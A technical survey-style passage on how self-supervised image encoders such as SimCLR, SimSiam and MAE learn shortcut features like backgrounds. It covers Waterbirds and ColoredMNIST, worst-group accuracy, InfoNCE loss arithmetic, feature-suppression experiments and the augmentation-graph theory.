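# Spurious correlations and out-of-distribution failure in self-supervised representation learning

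## Shortcut features and how their effect is measured

Self-supervised learning (SSL) trains a neural network on unlabelled data. The network learns from a task that a program can make from the data itself, such as recognising that two different crops come from the same photograph. Training produces an encoder, a function that turns an image into a list of numbers, typically several hundred or a few thousand, called an embedding or representation. An image classifier trained on these embeddings needs far fewer labels than one trained on raw pixels.

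A self-supervised encoder learns any regular pattern in its data, including patterns in the background. If most photographs of gulls show the sea, the encoder learns features of the sea along with those of the gull, and the sea is often easier to detect. A classifier built on this encoder may recognise gulls by the water behind them and fail on a gull in a car park. Researchers call this an out-of-distribution failure because the relationship between bird and background differs from that in the training data.

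### How SSL trains an encoder

SimCLR, published in 2020, is a contrastive method. It makes two views of every image in a mini-batch (the set of images the network processes in one training step) through random augmentations such as cropping, changing the colours and blurring. The encoder turns each view into an embedding. The loss falls when the embeddings of an image's two views (the anchor and its positive) are close together and those of other images in the batch (the negatives) are further away.

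SimSiam, from the same year, uses no negatives and trains the encoder only to match the two views. An encoder could do this perfectly by giving every image the same output, which would be useless. SimSiam avoids this by passing one view's output through a small extra network, the predictor, and treating the other view's output as a constant when it updates the weights. MAE (masked autoencoder, 2021) doesn't use pairs of views. It cuts an image into patches, hides most of them, and trains the encoder together with a second network, the decoder, to fill in the missing pixels. Users discard the decoder after training.

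None of these methods yields a classifier. To get one, researchers usually freeze the encoder, compute embeddings of labelled images, and fit a linear classifier (often logistic regression) to them, called a linear probe. For two classes, the probe predicts from the sign of $w \cdot f(x) + b$, where $f(x)$ is the embedding and only $w$ and $b$ are learned from the labels. It can therefore use only information that the encoder represents along some direction in the embedding space.

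### What makes a feature spurious

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with cows and camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a network can reach a low training error by distinguishing green from beige, but it then fails on a cow on a beach. The background is a shortcut feature, an easily learned property that co-occurs with the label in the training data but does not define it. The animal's shape is a core feature, which defines the label and stays predictive when the surroundings change. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when it is not expected to hold in the future as it held in the past. Training-set statistics therefore cannot establish whether a correlation is spurious, because that depends on future data.

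*Views Can Be Deceiving* (Hamidieh, Zhang et al., 2024) defines the spurious features of an unlabelled dataset as those that correlate strongly with core features in most examples but are of no use for downstream tasks. This definition is awkward to apply in SSL because the downstream task has not been chosen at pretraining time. For instance, if a photograph contains a large object and a small one, the large object may keep the encoder from learning the small one, but this does harm only if the later task is about the small object.

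*Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a thought experiment to show that whether a feature is spurious depends on the task. In it, the training images contain only waterbirds on water, labelled 0, and landbirds on land, labelled 1. If the task is renamed "water background or land background", the images and numeric labels stay the same, but the background becomes the core feature. An SSL encoder has even less information about the task because it never receives the labels, so nothing in pretraining marks a feature as spurious. An encoder that represents scenery in great detail may have an excellent pretraining loss, and it is useful for sorting photographs by scenery. It becomes a problem for classifying birds when it represents the scenery instead of the bird, or so much more prominently that a classifier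 fitted to a few labels uses the scenery.

With labels for both class and background, one can measure how each affects the embedding. In *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) group examples that share both a label $y$ and a value $d$ of the shortcut feature, then average the embeddings within each group to get $\mu^{(y,d)}$. They average the absolute differences between $\mu^{(y,d_1)}$ and $\mu^{(y,d_2)}$, where only the background changes, to get a "spurious direction". They do the same for $\mu^{(y_1,d)}$ and $\mu^{(y_2,d)}$, where only the class changes, to get a "core direction". In their theory, the error on the worst group rises as the classifier's weights align with the spurious direction and falls as they align with the core direction.

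### Waterbirds and ColoredMNIST

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset from two existing collections by cutting birds out of their original photographs and pasting them onto water backgrounds (ocean or lake) or land backgrounds (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other birds count as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class have the matching background. The 4,795 training images comprise 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land.

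In the test set, unlike the training set, half of each class appears on each background, with 2,255 landbirds and 642 waterbirds on land and the same numbers on water. Sagawa and colleagues did this because the rare groups would otherwise be too small to measure accuracy precisely. At the training proportions, only about 64 test waterbirds would appear on land, and an accuracy near 65% would have a standard error of about 6 percentage points, compared with about 2 for 642 images.

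Arjovsky and colleagues introduced ColoredMNIST, which is more artificial and much more extreme. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) describes its construction. Handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset get one label if they are 0–4 and another if they are 5–9, and each label is then flipped with a probability of 25%. Each digit is coloured red or green so that colour agrees with the resulting label in 80% of cases in one training environment, 90% in another, and 10% at test. *Fishr* (2021) notes that a classifier using only shape would score 75% at test. A classifier using only colour scores 85% on the pooled training data and 10% at test.

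In Waterbirds, the bird always determines the label, and a classifier that relies on the background gets 240 training images wrong. In ColoredMNIST, the label noise makes colour a better predictor than shape during training. The best possible classifier there follows colour wherever the two disagree, so shape adds nothing to its accuracy. Hamidieh and colleagues use a version of ColoredMNIST without label flipping, in which shape could reach 100% accuracy. A score of 80% is therefore higher than shape alone can achieve on the original dataset, but mediocre on their version.

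*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) adds a flipped version in which colour is the stable feature and the digit is the shortcut. The two versions are statistically the same problem with the roles swapped, so any difference in a network's results must come from how it processes colour and shape. The failures of invariant risk minimization were easier to see when colour was the stable feature.

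### What an average hides

Worst-group accuracy is a classifier's accuracy on the group where it does worst. The invented counts below show why it should be reported separately. They are for one classifier on two test sets of 10,000 birds each. In the skewed set, 95% of the birds in each class appear against their usual background, compared with 50% in the balanced set.

| Group | Accuracy | Skewed set: images | Correct | Balanced set: images | Correct |
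|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 99% | 7,600 | 7,524 | 4,000 | 3,960 |
| Landbird on water | 70% | 400 | 280 | 4,000 | 2,800 |
| Waterbird on water | 97% | 1,900 | 1,843 | 1,000 | 970 |
| Waterbird on land | 40% | 100 | 40 | 1,000 | 400 |
| All | | 10,000 | 9,687 (96.9%) | 10,000 | 8,130 (81.3%) |

The classifier gets 60% of waterbirds on land wrong, but these errors make up only 60 of the 10,000 images in the skewed set. When the mix of groups changes, the same classifier's average accuracy drops by more than 15 points, while its worst-group accuracy stays at 40%. Published averages also depend on the mix of groups used. Sagawa and colleagues test on balanced backgrounds but weight each group by its share of the training data, so their averages correspond to the skewed set.

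Liu and colleagues report 90.7% average and 64.9% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for ordinary supervised training, which minimises the average loss. When they trained and tested a network on images with the backgrounds removed, worst-group accuracy was 85.6%. Roughly 21 points of the shortfall from 100% are therefore associated with the background, and the remaining 14 or so have other causes, presumably that some of the birds are hard to tell apart. The 85.6% figure is not a firm upper limit, because several published methods exceed it on the full images, which Liu and colleagues take as a possible sign of overfitting to the benchmark.

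Baseline accuracy varies between papers. Park and colleagues report 84.1% average and 69.1% worst-group accuracy for ordinary training, while Sagawa and colleagues report 97.3% and 60.0%, both using a ResNet-50. Different ways of averaging may explain part of the difference in average accuracy, but they cannot explain the difference in worst-group accuracy, which is highly sensitive to training details. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped ordinary training early, average accuracy was still 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy fell to 6.7%. A remedy's gain therefore means little unless the baseline was trained with the same set-up.

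### Worst group and worst environment

Anyone with a labelled test set can compute worst-group accuracy. Theoretical work more often concerns worst-case risk, the largest expected loss of a model over a stated set of environments, where an environment is a data distribution with its own dependence between label and shortcut feature. Arjovsky and colleagues write it as

$$R^{\mathrm{OOD}}(f) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}} R^e(f),$$

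with $R^e(f)$ for the expected loss of the predictor $f$ in environment $e$. Their set $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}$ includes environments that nobody has observed, even hypothetical ones.

How the worst-case risk relates to the loss of the worst group depends on the set of environments. Sagawa and colleagues allow every possible mixture of the groups. The expected loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, which is largest when all the weight is on the group with the highest loss, so for this set the worst-case risk equals the loss of the worst group. For the invented classifier, the worst environment would contain only waterbirds on land.

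Now suppose that only the backgrounds can change and the classes stay at four landbirds to one waterbird. The worst environment then puts every landbird on water and every waterbird on land, giving an accuracy of $0.8 \times 70\% + 0.2 \times 40\% = 64\%$, well above the worst group's 40%. On ColoredMNIST, a classifier that predicts from colour alone likewise scores 10% in the test environment but 0% in the groups where colour and label disagree.

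The set can also be much wider than any mixture of groups. In an example by Arjovsky and colleagues, $X_1$ influences $Y$ and $Y$ influences $X_2$:

$$Y = X_1 + \text{noise of variance } \sigma^2, \qquad X_2 = Y + \text{noise of variance } 1.$$

A least-squares prediction of $Y$ from both inputs gives $X_1$ the weight $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ and $X_2$ the weight $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$. At $\sigma^2 = 10$, about 91% of the weight is on $X_2$, which is an effect of $Y$ and not a cause. The set of environments includes some that fix $X_2$ at a million regardless of $Y$, so this predictor's worst-case risk is unbounded, while that of the predictor using only $X_1$ is finite. A test set divided into known groups would not reveal this. A theorem about worst-case risk applies directly to a benchmark's worst group only if the theorem's environments include each group by itself. Even then, the theorem is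 about loss, which can change while accuracy stays the same.

### Probe protocols

With SSL, low worst-group accuracy may mean that the encoder represents the bird poorly, or that the probe relies on the background even though the encoder represents the bird well enough. The probe can do this because, on labels with the Waterbirds skew, using only the background is already right 95% of the time. Training the probe on group-balanced labels, with equal numbers from every group, helps separate these explanations because the background then carries no information about the label. If worst-group accuracy is still low, the encoder is the more likely cause.

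For supervised networks, this check often shows that the encoder is not at fault. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer of an ordinarily trained network on group-balanced data. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 64.9% to 89.7%. The network's features evidently already encoded the bird, but the original last layer used that information poorly. Hamidieh and colleagues ran the same kind of check on SSL encoders. They pretrained on skewed data, froze the encoder, discarded images from the larger groups until the labels were balanced, and fitted a logistic regression. A gap between average and worst-group accuracy remained on every dataset they tried, and they concluded that retraining the last layer on balanced data is not enough for SSL.

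That conclusion is plausible, but the check relies on very little data. Cutting every group in the Waterbirds training set to the size of the smallest leaves $4 \times 56 = 224$ images, fewer than the 512 numbers in the embedding of the ResNet-18 they used. A probe with more weights than examples can fit its labels in many different ways, and the result depends on which fit it finds. On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces where the label is hair colour and the shortcut is gender, Hamidieh and colleagues compared probes with and without an L1 penalty, which penalizes the total size of the probe's weights. The penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 66.1% to 77.5% on the same frozen encoder. Their own remedy, which changes the pretraining, later added 5.6 points on that dataset.

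Worst-group accuracy therefore depends on both the encoder and the probe protocol. A probe trained on skewed labels measures the accuracy a user would get without knowing about the shortcut, and an encoder can do badly on this measure but well with a balanced probe. The choice of penalty and the tuning method also affect the result. Choosing settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set requires group labels that many users will not have. If one paper reports 60% with a skewed probe and another reports 70% with a balanced one, the difference could come entirely from the probes.

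## Why an easy feature can satisfy the contrastive loss

Contrastive training can produce an encoder that represents the core feature badly, because the loss depends only on how well images can be distinguished by their embeddings. If an easy feature distinguishes them well enough, the loss is already low and the encoder may never learn the core feature. Researchers call this feature suppression.

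### Picking the positive out of N candidates

SimCLR's loss is a version of InfoNCE, which *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) introduced. Each anchor has $N$ candidates in the batch, namely its positive and $N-1$ negatives. The loss for that anchor is

$$\ell = -\ln \frac{e^{s^+/\tau}}{e^{s^+/\tau} + \sum_{i=1}^{N-1} e^{s_i^-/\tau}}.$$

$s^+$ is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the anchor and the positive. It is 1 if the embeddings point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. $s_i^-$ is the same quantity for the $i$-th negative. The temperature $\tau$ is a positive number, usually below 1, and lowering it magnifies differences in similarity. The fraction is the probability a classifier would give to the positive when picking the anchor's partner out of the $N$ candidates. SimCLR uses both views of every image, so a batch of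 $n$ images gives each anchor $2n-1$ candidates.

Writing out the logarithm gives two terms:

$$\ell = -\frac{s^+}{\tau} + \ln\Big(e^{s^+/\tau} + \sum_{i=1}^{N-1} e^{s_i^-/\tau}\Big).$$

One term of the contrastive loss falls as the representations of two views of the same image move together, and the other falls as the representations of different images move apart. Encoding any property that both views share and that differs between images can lower the loss, whether or not the property has anything to do with the object in the picture.

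With 256 candidates, an encoder that scores them all equally gives the positive a probability of 1/256, and the loss is $\ln 256 = 5.55$ nats (one bit is 0.69 nats). Suppose the encoder has learned one bit that both views share, such as "land or water", with the two values equally common. It can rule out every candidate with the wrong value, but it can't distinguish between the rest. If $M$ negatives have the same value as the anchor, the loss is $\ln(1+M)$. $M$ averages 127.5, and the loss is about 4.85 nats. With a random code of $k$ bits, each negative matches the anchor with probability $2^{-k}$, which gives the values below.

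| What the encoder has learned | Matching negatives, N = 256 | Loss, N = 256 | Loss, N = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 255 | 5.55 | 8.32 |
| 1 bit | 127.5 | 4.85 | 7.62 |
| 8-bit random code | 1.0 | 0.57 | 2.80 |
| 16-bit random code | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.04 |

A two-valued background therefore can't satisfy the loss by itself. It removes at most 0.69 of the 5.55 nats, and the encoder must learn something else to remove the rest. But the scenery in a photograph contains far more than one bit. The shape of the waves, the colour of the sky and the position of the trees may together identify an image almost uniquely, and if they survive the augmentations, they can work like the 16-bit code. People who say that an encoder "uses the background" should specify whether they mean the two-valued background or these details.

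A two-valued background can make the class less useful for lowering the contrastive loss. In the Waterbirds training set, representing the background alone lowers the loss by 0.57 nats (less than the 0.69 for an even split, because land is more common than water), and representing the class of bird alone lowers it by 0.54. But the background predicts the class in 95% of cases, so once the encoder represents the background, learning the class as well lowers the loss by only about another 0.17 nats. That is a small part of a loss of more than 5 nats, and many irrelevant details of the photograph would lower the loss by more.

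The task gets harder only slowly as the batch grows. Each doubling of $N$ adds 0.69 nats to the loss from random guessing, and one more random bit in the code can offset that increase. The last column has 4,096 candidates, sixteen times as many as 256, but a code needs only four more bits to do as well. The difference between $\ln N$ and the loss is also a lower bound on the mutual information between the two views, which measures how much knowing one view reduces uncertainty about the other. *Simpler, Faster, Stronger* (2021) notes that this estimate can't exceed the logarithm of the number of samples.

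The mutual information estimate does not measure how good the encoder is. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* that InfoNCE is not a valid estimator of mutual information. They modified the loss to make the estimates accurate, but the resulting representations did no better on downstream tasks.

Temperature matters more than batch size here. The table applies when the encoder can make the scores of non-matching candidates negligible, which is nearly true at a temperature of 0.05 but far from true at 0.5, because cosine similarity has a limited range. At 0.5, even if the positive matches the anchor exactly and all 255 negatives are at right angles to it, the negatives add $255 \times e^{-2} = 34.5$ to the denominator for every 1 from the positive, and the loss is 3.57. An 8-bit code reaches a loss of 3.59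 under the same conditions, so learning anything beyond those 8 bits can lower the loss by only about 0.02 nats. A single bit, with its two values mapped to opposite directions, lowers the loss to 4.87. This is a third of the reduction possible at this temperature, compared with an eighth when the encoder can separate the scores freely. High temperatures should therefore favour a few coarse features.

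### Random bits and competing digits

If the bit count is right, a random code of about a dozen bits should be enough to stop a contrastive encoder from learning much else. Chen, Luo and Li (2020) tested this in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses* with a dataset they called RandBit. They gave each RGB image a random integer, wrote it in binary, and added each bit as an extra channel with the same value at every pixel. SimCLR's augmentations changed only the colour channels, so both views of an image had identical bits.

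On MNIST, a few bits made the accuracy of a linear probe collapse. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, fewer than 15 bits reduced accuracy to the level of an encoder that ignores the colour channels. Fifteen overestimates the information added, because two images can draw the same integer. The same effect occurred on ImageNet.

Larger batches didn't prevent it, nor did other versions of the contrastive loss or momentum contrast (MoCo), which keeps a memory of earlier negatives. Lower temperatures helped slightly but made the encoders worse when there were no added bits. In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues trained with just the loss term that spreads the embeddings out, using images that contained only random bits. The term stopped improving after a few bits, and each extra bit required a batch twice as large. They estimated that 30 bits would need a batch of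 more than a billion images.

RandBit is an extreme case, since real photographs don't carry an identifying number that survives augmentation. The paper's second dataset, DigitOnImageNet, is a little closer to a real image. It assigns an MNIST digit to each ImageNet photograph and copies it to nine fixed places before the usual augmentations are applied. With more unique digits, fewer photographs share each one, so the digit becomes more useful for telling photographs apart. As the number of unique digits rose, the SimCLR encoder became better at recognising digits and much worse at recognising ImageNet objects. A supervised network trained on the same images with ImageNet labels hardly changed. Batch size again made a negligible difference.

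In the third dataset, MultiDigits, the competing features are both objects. Each image has two digits on a 112 × 112 pixel canvas. One digit is always 20 × 20, while the other varies in size. The table gives the accuracy of a linear probe on the small digit.

| Size of the other digit | 20 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 99.1% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.1% | 99.1% | 99.0% |
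| SimCLR, τ = 0.05 | 97.8% | 96.2% | 96.5% | 88.5% | 74.5% | 39.9% |
| SimCLR, τ = 0.2 | 98.7% | 98.3% | 87.5% | 24.9% | 19.8% | 20.3% |
| Untrained network | 16.5% | 16.6% | 16.6% | 16.6% | 16.9% | 16.5% |

At the higher temperature, once the large digit reaches 60 × 60, the encoder represents the small digit barely better than an untrained network does. Accuracy on the large digit stays at about 99%. The number of objects doesn't seem to be the problem, because SimCLR still scored about 99% when Chen and colleagues put eight digits of equal size on the canvas. At 60 × 60, accuracy on the small digit is 64 percentage points higher at the lower temperature. This is a larger effect than Chen and colleagues suggest; they call it limited because accuracy falls at both settings.

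In RandBit, the added bits are independent of the class, but suppression still happens. Feature suppression is therefore a different problem from spurious correlation, although the two can occur together, as the Waterbirds arithmetic suggests. Balancing the classes against the shortcut in the training data would also not prevent suppression by itself.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets are not fully realistic, and later evidence from real images is thin. *CytoNet* (2025) checks SimCLR on microscope images of the human brain, where the aim is to recognise cortical areas by their cell structure. For four randomly chosen image patches, the nearest neighbours in the embedding space mostly shared general tissue appearance and blood vessel patterns, and often came from a different cortical area. This illustrates a shortcut, but four patches are too few to show how common it is.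 Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Flow Encoders*, give watermarks as another example of a superficial pattern that can lead such objectives to miss high-level features, and they propose a different objective.

### Different features at the same loss

One might hope that suppression is a sign of poor optimisation, and that an encoder with the lowest possible loss would represent everything. Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, show that this is not so. They consider the limit of infinitely many negatives. After subtracting a constant, the loss becomes

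$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{2\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x)-f(x^+)\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}_{x^+}\ln \mathbb{E}_{x^-}\, e^{f(x^+)^\top f(x^-)/\tau},$$

where $f(x)$ is an embedding of length 1, $x^+$ is the positive and $x^-$ is a random negative. The first term is zero if both views get the same embedding. The second is smallest if the embeddings are spread evenly over the sphere.

Suppose that colour and shape each take values spread evenly over a sphere with as many dimensions as the embedding. An encoder that outputs only the colour gives both views of an image the same output and covers the sphere evenly, so it reaches the minimum of the loss. So does an encoder that outputs only the shape, since either feature carries enough bits to identify the image. This example doesn't show which encoder training will find, and real features are not spread this evenly. But it does show that minimising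 the loss doesn't guarantee that an encoder learns both features.

Robinson and colleagues then trained 33 SimCLR encoders with different settings on Trifeature, a set of images in which colour, shape and texture each take one of ten values. Encoders with a lower loss tended to be better at colour but worse at shape and texture. The researchers also trained seven encoders on photographs with copies of an MNIST digit pasted on top, and a lower loss correlated with better digit recognition and worse object recognition. These are correlations across a modest number of runs, and the settings that changed the loss may also have changed the features directly. Still, anyone who chooses between encoders by their pretraining loss could easily choose the wrong one.

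Their next experiment varied how hard it is to pick out the positive, by lowering the temperature or by sampling more negatives that resemble the anchor ("hard" negatives). Easy settings gave encoders that represented colour well and the other two features poorly, and hard settings reversed this. Ten colours carry only 3.3 bits, so colour can't satisfy the loss by itself here. The effect of temperature fits the earlier arithmetic, because there is little to gain from adding features at a high temperature.

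A second result explains why hard negatives lead an encoder to learn one feature and lose another. If the anchor, the positive and all the negatives have the same value of some feature, that feature doesn't help identify the positive, and any encoder that minimises the limiting loss suppresses it. Concentrating on negatives with the same colour as the anchor therefore pushes the encoder to learn shape and discard colour. This is useful for removing a known shortcut, and it is the basis of training on batches that share one shortcut value, but it is a drawback when the shortcut feature is unknown.

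Implicit feature modification (IFM), the remedy that Robinson and colleagues propose, aims to avoid this trade. At each step it shifts the embedding of the positive away from the anchor, and those of the negatives towards it, by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss most. This weakens whatever the encoder currently uses to tell them apart. The best shift has a simple formula, and the modified loss is

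$$\ell_\varepsilon = -\ln \frac{e^{(s^+-\varepsilon)/\tau}}{e^{(s^+-\varepsilon)/\tau} + \sum_{i} e^{(s_i^-+\varepsilon)/\tau}}.$$

Training minimises the average of this loss and the ordinary loss, which also favours keeping the features the encoder already has. The extra computation is negligible.

On Trifeature, IFM improved the linear readout of colour, shape and texture together at all three temperatures tested. On ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it raised MoCo-v2's accuracy from 80.4% to between 80.7% and 81.1%, depending on $\varepsilon$. On a medical dataset of patients with chronic lung disease, the largest gain was in predicting a measure of lung function, where the share of variance explained rose from 0.566 to 0.615. Gains on the other outcomes were mostly smaller, and Robinson and colleagues note that not all of them were statistically significant. On one measure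 of emphysema, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ lowered accuracy from 81.8% to 80.6%, while $\varepsilon = 1$ raised it to 82.9%.

These are useful improvements for a change of two lines of code, but they are averages over whole test sets, so they don't show what happens to the worst group. A shortcut that identifies images almost perfectly could also probably still satisfy the loss under IFM. The formula multiplies the weight of every negative, relative to the positive, by $e^{2\varepsilon/\tau}$, which is 2.7 when $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\tau = 0.2$. For the idealised 16-bit code in the table, this would raise the loss from 0.003 to about 0.005 nats.

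Other proposals choose the negatives differently. *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026), a paper on audio embeddings, describes a 2024 method that draws each anchor's negatives from the anchor's own cluster. According to the paper, such work treats suppression as a fault in the loss or the sampling, to be fixed on a given dataset. The paper instead examines what the training corpus contains.

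Papers also define suppression differently. Robinson and colleagues count a feature as suppressed only if the distribution of embeddings is the same whatever value the feature takes. *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a much weaker condition. It fixes a list of target features, and an encoder suppresses features relative to that list if the list contains a feature that no linear function of the embedding reproduces exactly. Almost any real encoder suppresses something under this definition. But the definition makes explicit that a feature may be present in the embedding even if a linear probe can't recover it. A low probe score alone doesn't show whether the feature is missing or present in a form the probe can't recover.

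Wu and colleagues replace InfoNCE with a criterion that favours a large spread between images relative to the spread between views of one image. They report better results than the self-supervised baselines in all their experiments, including the diagnosis of a rare leukaemia. The held-out group in the leukaemia experiment had only 24 patients, so one patient changes the accuracy by about 4 percentage points.

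### Which solution training prefers

If many encoders reach the same loss, something other than the loss must determine which one training finds. In *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023) attribute this to simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient descent to find simple solutions. They take the simplest solution to be the minimum-norm one, whose weights have the smallest sum of squares among all solutions with the lowest loss.

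In one theoretical model, each image has a class feature (dog or cat), a subclass feature (fluffy or not) and several irrelevant features (such as grass or forest in the background). The encoder is linear and is trained with a variant of the contrastive loss that is easier to analyse than InfoNCE. Each feature has a variance, which measures how strongly it separates the images. If the embedding has too few dimensions for all the features, the minimum-norm solution keeps those with the largest variance and gives the others zero weight.

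For example, suppose the embedding has three dimensions and the background is the only irrelevant feature. The average image takes up one dimension, and the subclass, with variance 1, takes up another. The class has variance 0.64, so the third dimension goes to the class if the background's variance is 0.5 and to the background if it is 0.7. In the second case, the embedding loses the class, even though another solution with the same loss retains it. In simulations with gradient descent, Xue and colleagues found that the trained weights switched between the class and the background when their variances were equal.

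This suggests using a larger embedding. On a version of CIFAR-100 with one random bit added, widening the network from 4 to 128 raised accuracy on the 20 broad classes from 23.5% to 57.4%. Widening also gives the network more capacity, so less suppression may explain only part of the gain. A larger embedding doesn't always help, however. Xue and colleagues prove that if every image has its own irrelevant feature, and augmentation disturbs the class feature but leaves the irrelevant one intact, the minimum-norm solution ignores the class however large the embedding is. Their experiment with 15 random bits on MNIST is consistent with this. In that situation, the augmentation has to disrupt the irrelevant feature.

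The same theory covers class collapse, a related failure of supervised contrastive learning, in which all images with the same label count as positives. The encoder may then merge the subclasses within a label, such as fluffy and short-haired dogs. Again, the minimum-norm solution does this, but not every solution with the lowest loss does. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 learned the subclasses and then lost them, with subclass accuracy rising for about 200 epochs before falling. Adding the supervised and unsupervised losses reduces both failures. On MNIST with random bits, the combined loss raised class accuracy from 61.2% to 79.4%, but it requires labels during pretraining.

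The theory's weakest step is the one from minimum-norm solutions to real training. Xue and colleagues present it as a conjecture and note that researchers still disagree about which solutions gradient descent tends to find in problems of this type. The theorems are also limited to linear encoders. In the model for limited embeddings, every combination of class and background is equally common, so the theory, like RandBit, covers competition between independent features, not correlated ones.

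*Whence the Voice?* (2026) extends the idea to a model that locates sounds in videos with two sound sources. The source with the larger similarity at the start of training dominates and suppresses learning of the other. This supports the general explanation, but the advantage comes from initial similarity rather than larger variance, and the method's thresholding step strengthens the effect.

### SimSiam and MAE

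SimSiam has no negatives, so the bit count doesn't apply because there are no $N$ candidates to choose from. SimSiam treats one view's output as a constant, which according to *VICReg* (2021) serves the same purpose as negatives in other methods. In *Towards Demystifying Representation Learning with Non-contrastive Self-supervision*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) analysed SimSiam and the similar method BYOL for linear networks. They found that weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights during training, acts as a threshold, so the network discards features that vary a lot under augmentation and keeps those that vary little.

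A background that survives cropping and colour changes would pass this threshold. The core feature would also pass if it were equally stable, so the analysis explains why a shortcut stays in the embedding but not why it would suppress other features. The most direct evidence that suppression occurs in methods without negatives is a preliminary experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which BYOL also failed on RandBit. They expected other such methods to behave similarly but left the tests to future work.

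The argument applies less well to MAE, whose loss is the squared error on the hidden pixels. A random code that identifies the image doesn't help the model fill in a missing wing. Each hidden part of the picture contributes its own error, so a shortcut can reduce the error only on the parts it helps predict. Chen and colleagues found that random bits had far less effect on a variational autoencoder, which also reconstructs its input, than on SimCLR, but they didn't test MAE.

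Reconstruction has a different bias. *Theoretical Foundations of Representation Learning using Unlabeled Data* (2025) notes that encoders trained this way ignore features with little effect on the reconstruction error. A small bird in front of a large, detailed landscape is one such feature. In *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared reconstruction with methods that match two views, using linear models and data with added irrelevant noise. Both approaches needed augmentations that vary the irrelevant features, and unlike in supervised learning, unlimited data couldn't make up for their absence. The augmentations could be chosen less carefully for reconstruction than for view matching when the irrelevant features were weak, but had to be chosen more carefully when those features were strong. In their image experiments, MAE was considerably less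 robust to severe corruption than BYOL and DINO, neither of which uses negatives. The noise in their theory is independent of the important features, so the comparison doesn't directly cover a background that predicts the label.

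## How augmentations link images that share a background

The augmentations determine which features two views of an image share. A random crop can keep as little as 8% of a photograph (Shen, Jones et al., 2022, *Connect, Not Collapse*), so some crops of a duck on a lake show only water. A photograph of a sparrow over a similar lake can yield almost identical crops of water. Training pulls the embedding of each water crop towards those of other views of the same photograph, which may show the bird. Because the encoder gives near-identical crops near-identical embeddings, the shared background also brings views of the duck and the sparrow closer together in the embedding space, even though no positive pair combines the two photographs.

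### The augmentation graph

HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, describe these links with a graph. Its nodes are all the views that augmentation could produce from any image in the population. The edge between views $x$ and $x'$ has the weight

$$w_{xx'} = \mathbb{E}_{\bar x}\big[\mathcal{A}(x\mid\bar x)\,\mathcal{A}(x'\mid\bar x)\big],$$

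where $\bar x$ is a random source image and $\mathcal{A}(x\mid\bar x)$ is the probability that augmentation turns it into $x$. The weight is therefore the chance that $x$ and $x'$ appear as the two views of one source. Two photographs in a training set almost never produce exactly the same view, so a graph of the training set alone would be nearly empty. The theory uses the whole population instead.

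HaoChen and colleagues pair the graph with a loss that is easier to analyse than InfoNCE, the spectral contrastive loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(f) = -2\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)^\top f(x^+)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)^\top f(x^-))^2\big].$$

As before, $x^+$ is the positive and $x^-$ is a random negative, but the loss now penalizes the squared similarity between the negative and the anchor. In benchmark tests by HaoChen and colleagues, this loss matched or beat several established methods, including SimCLR.

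Expanding the squares shows that this loss equals $\lVert \bar A - FF^\top\rVert^2$ up to a constant. The matrix $\bar A$ contains the edge weights, each divided by $\sqrt{w_x w_{x'}}$, where $w_x$ is the total weight at $x$. The rows of $F$ are the embeddings, each scaled by $\sqrt{w_x}$. With $k$ numbers per embedding, $FF^\top$ has rank at most $k$, and the best approximation of that rank keeps the $k$ largest eigenvalues of $\bar A$ and their eigenvectors. An eigenvector assigns a number to every view, and its eigenvalue is large if strongly linked views get similar numbers. Each eigenvector that the encoder keeps lowers the loss by the square of its eigenvalue. When $k$ is limited, minimizing the loss therefore favors the features that survive augmentation most reliably, whether or not they are useful for a later task.

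HaoChen and colleagues also prove that a linear probe on the best encoder has an error of at most about $\alpha/\rho^2$. Here $\alpha$ is the error of a classifier that has to recover the class from a single view, and $\rho$ is large if the graph has no more than about $k/2$ weakly connected parts. They expect $\alpha$ to be tiny because crops of a husky and a Birman cat almost never coincide. But crops of bare water can come from photos of different kinds of birds, so $\alpha$ isn't tiny there and the bound is weak. The probe may still succeed, since $\alpha/\rho^2$ is only an upper limit on its error.

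### Features that augmentation leaves alone

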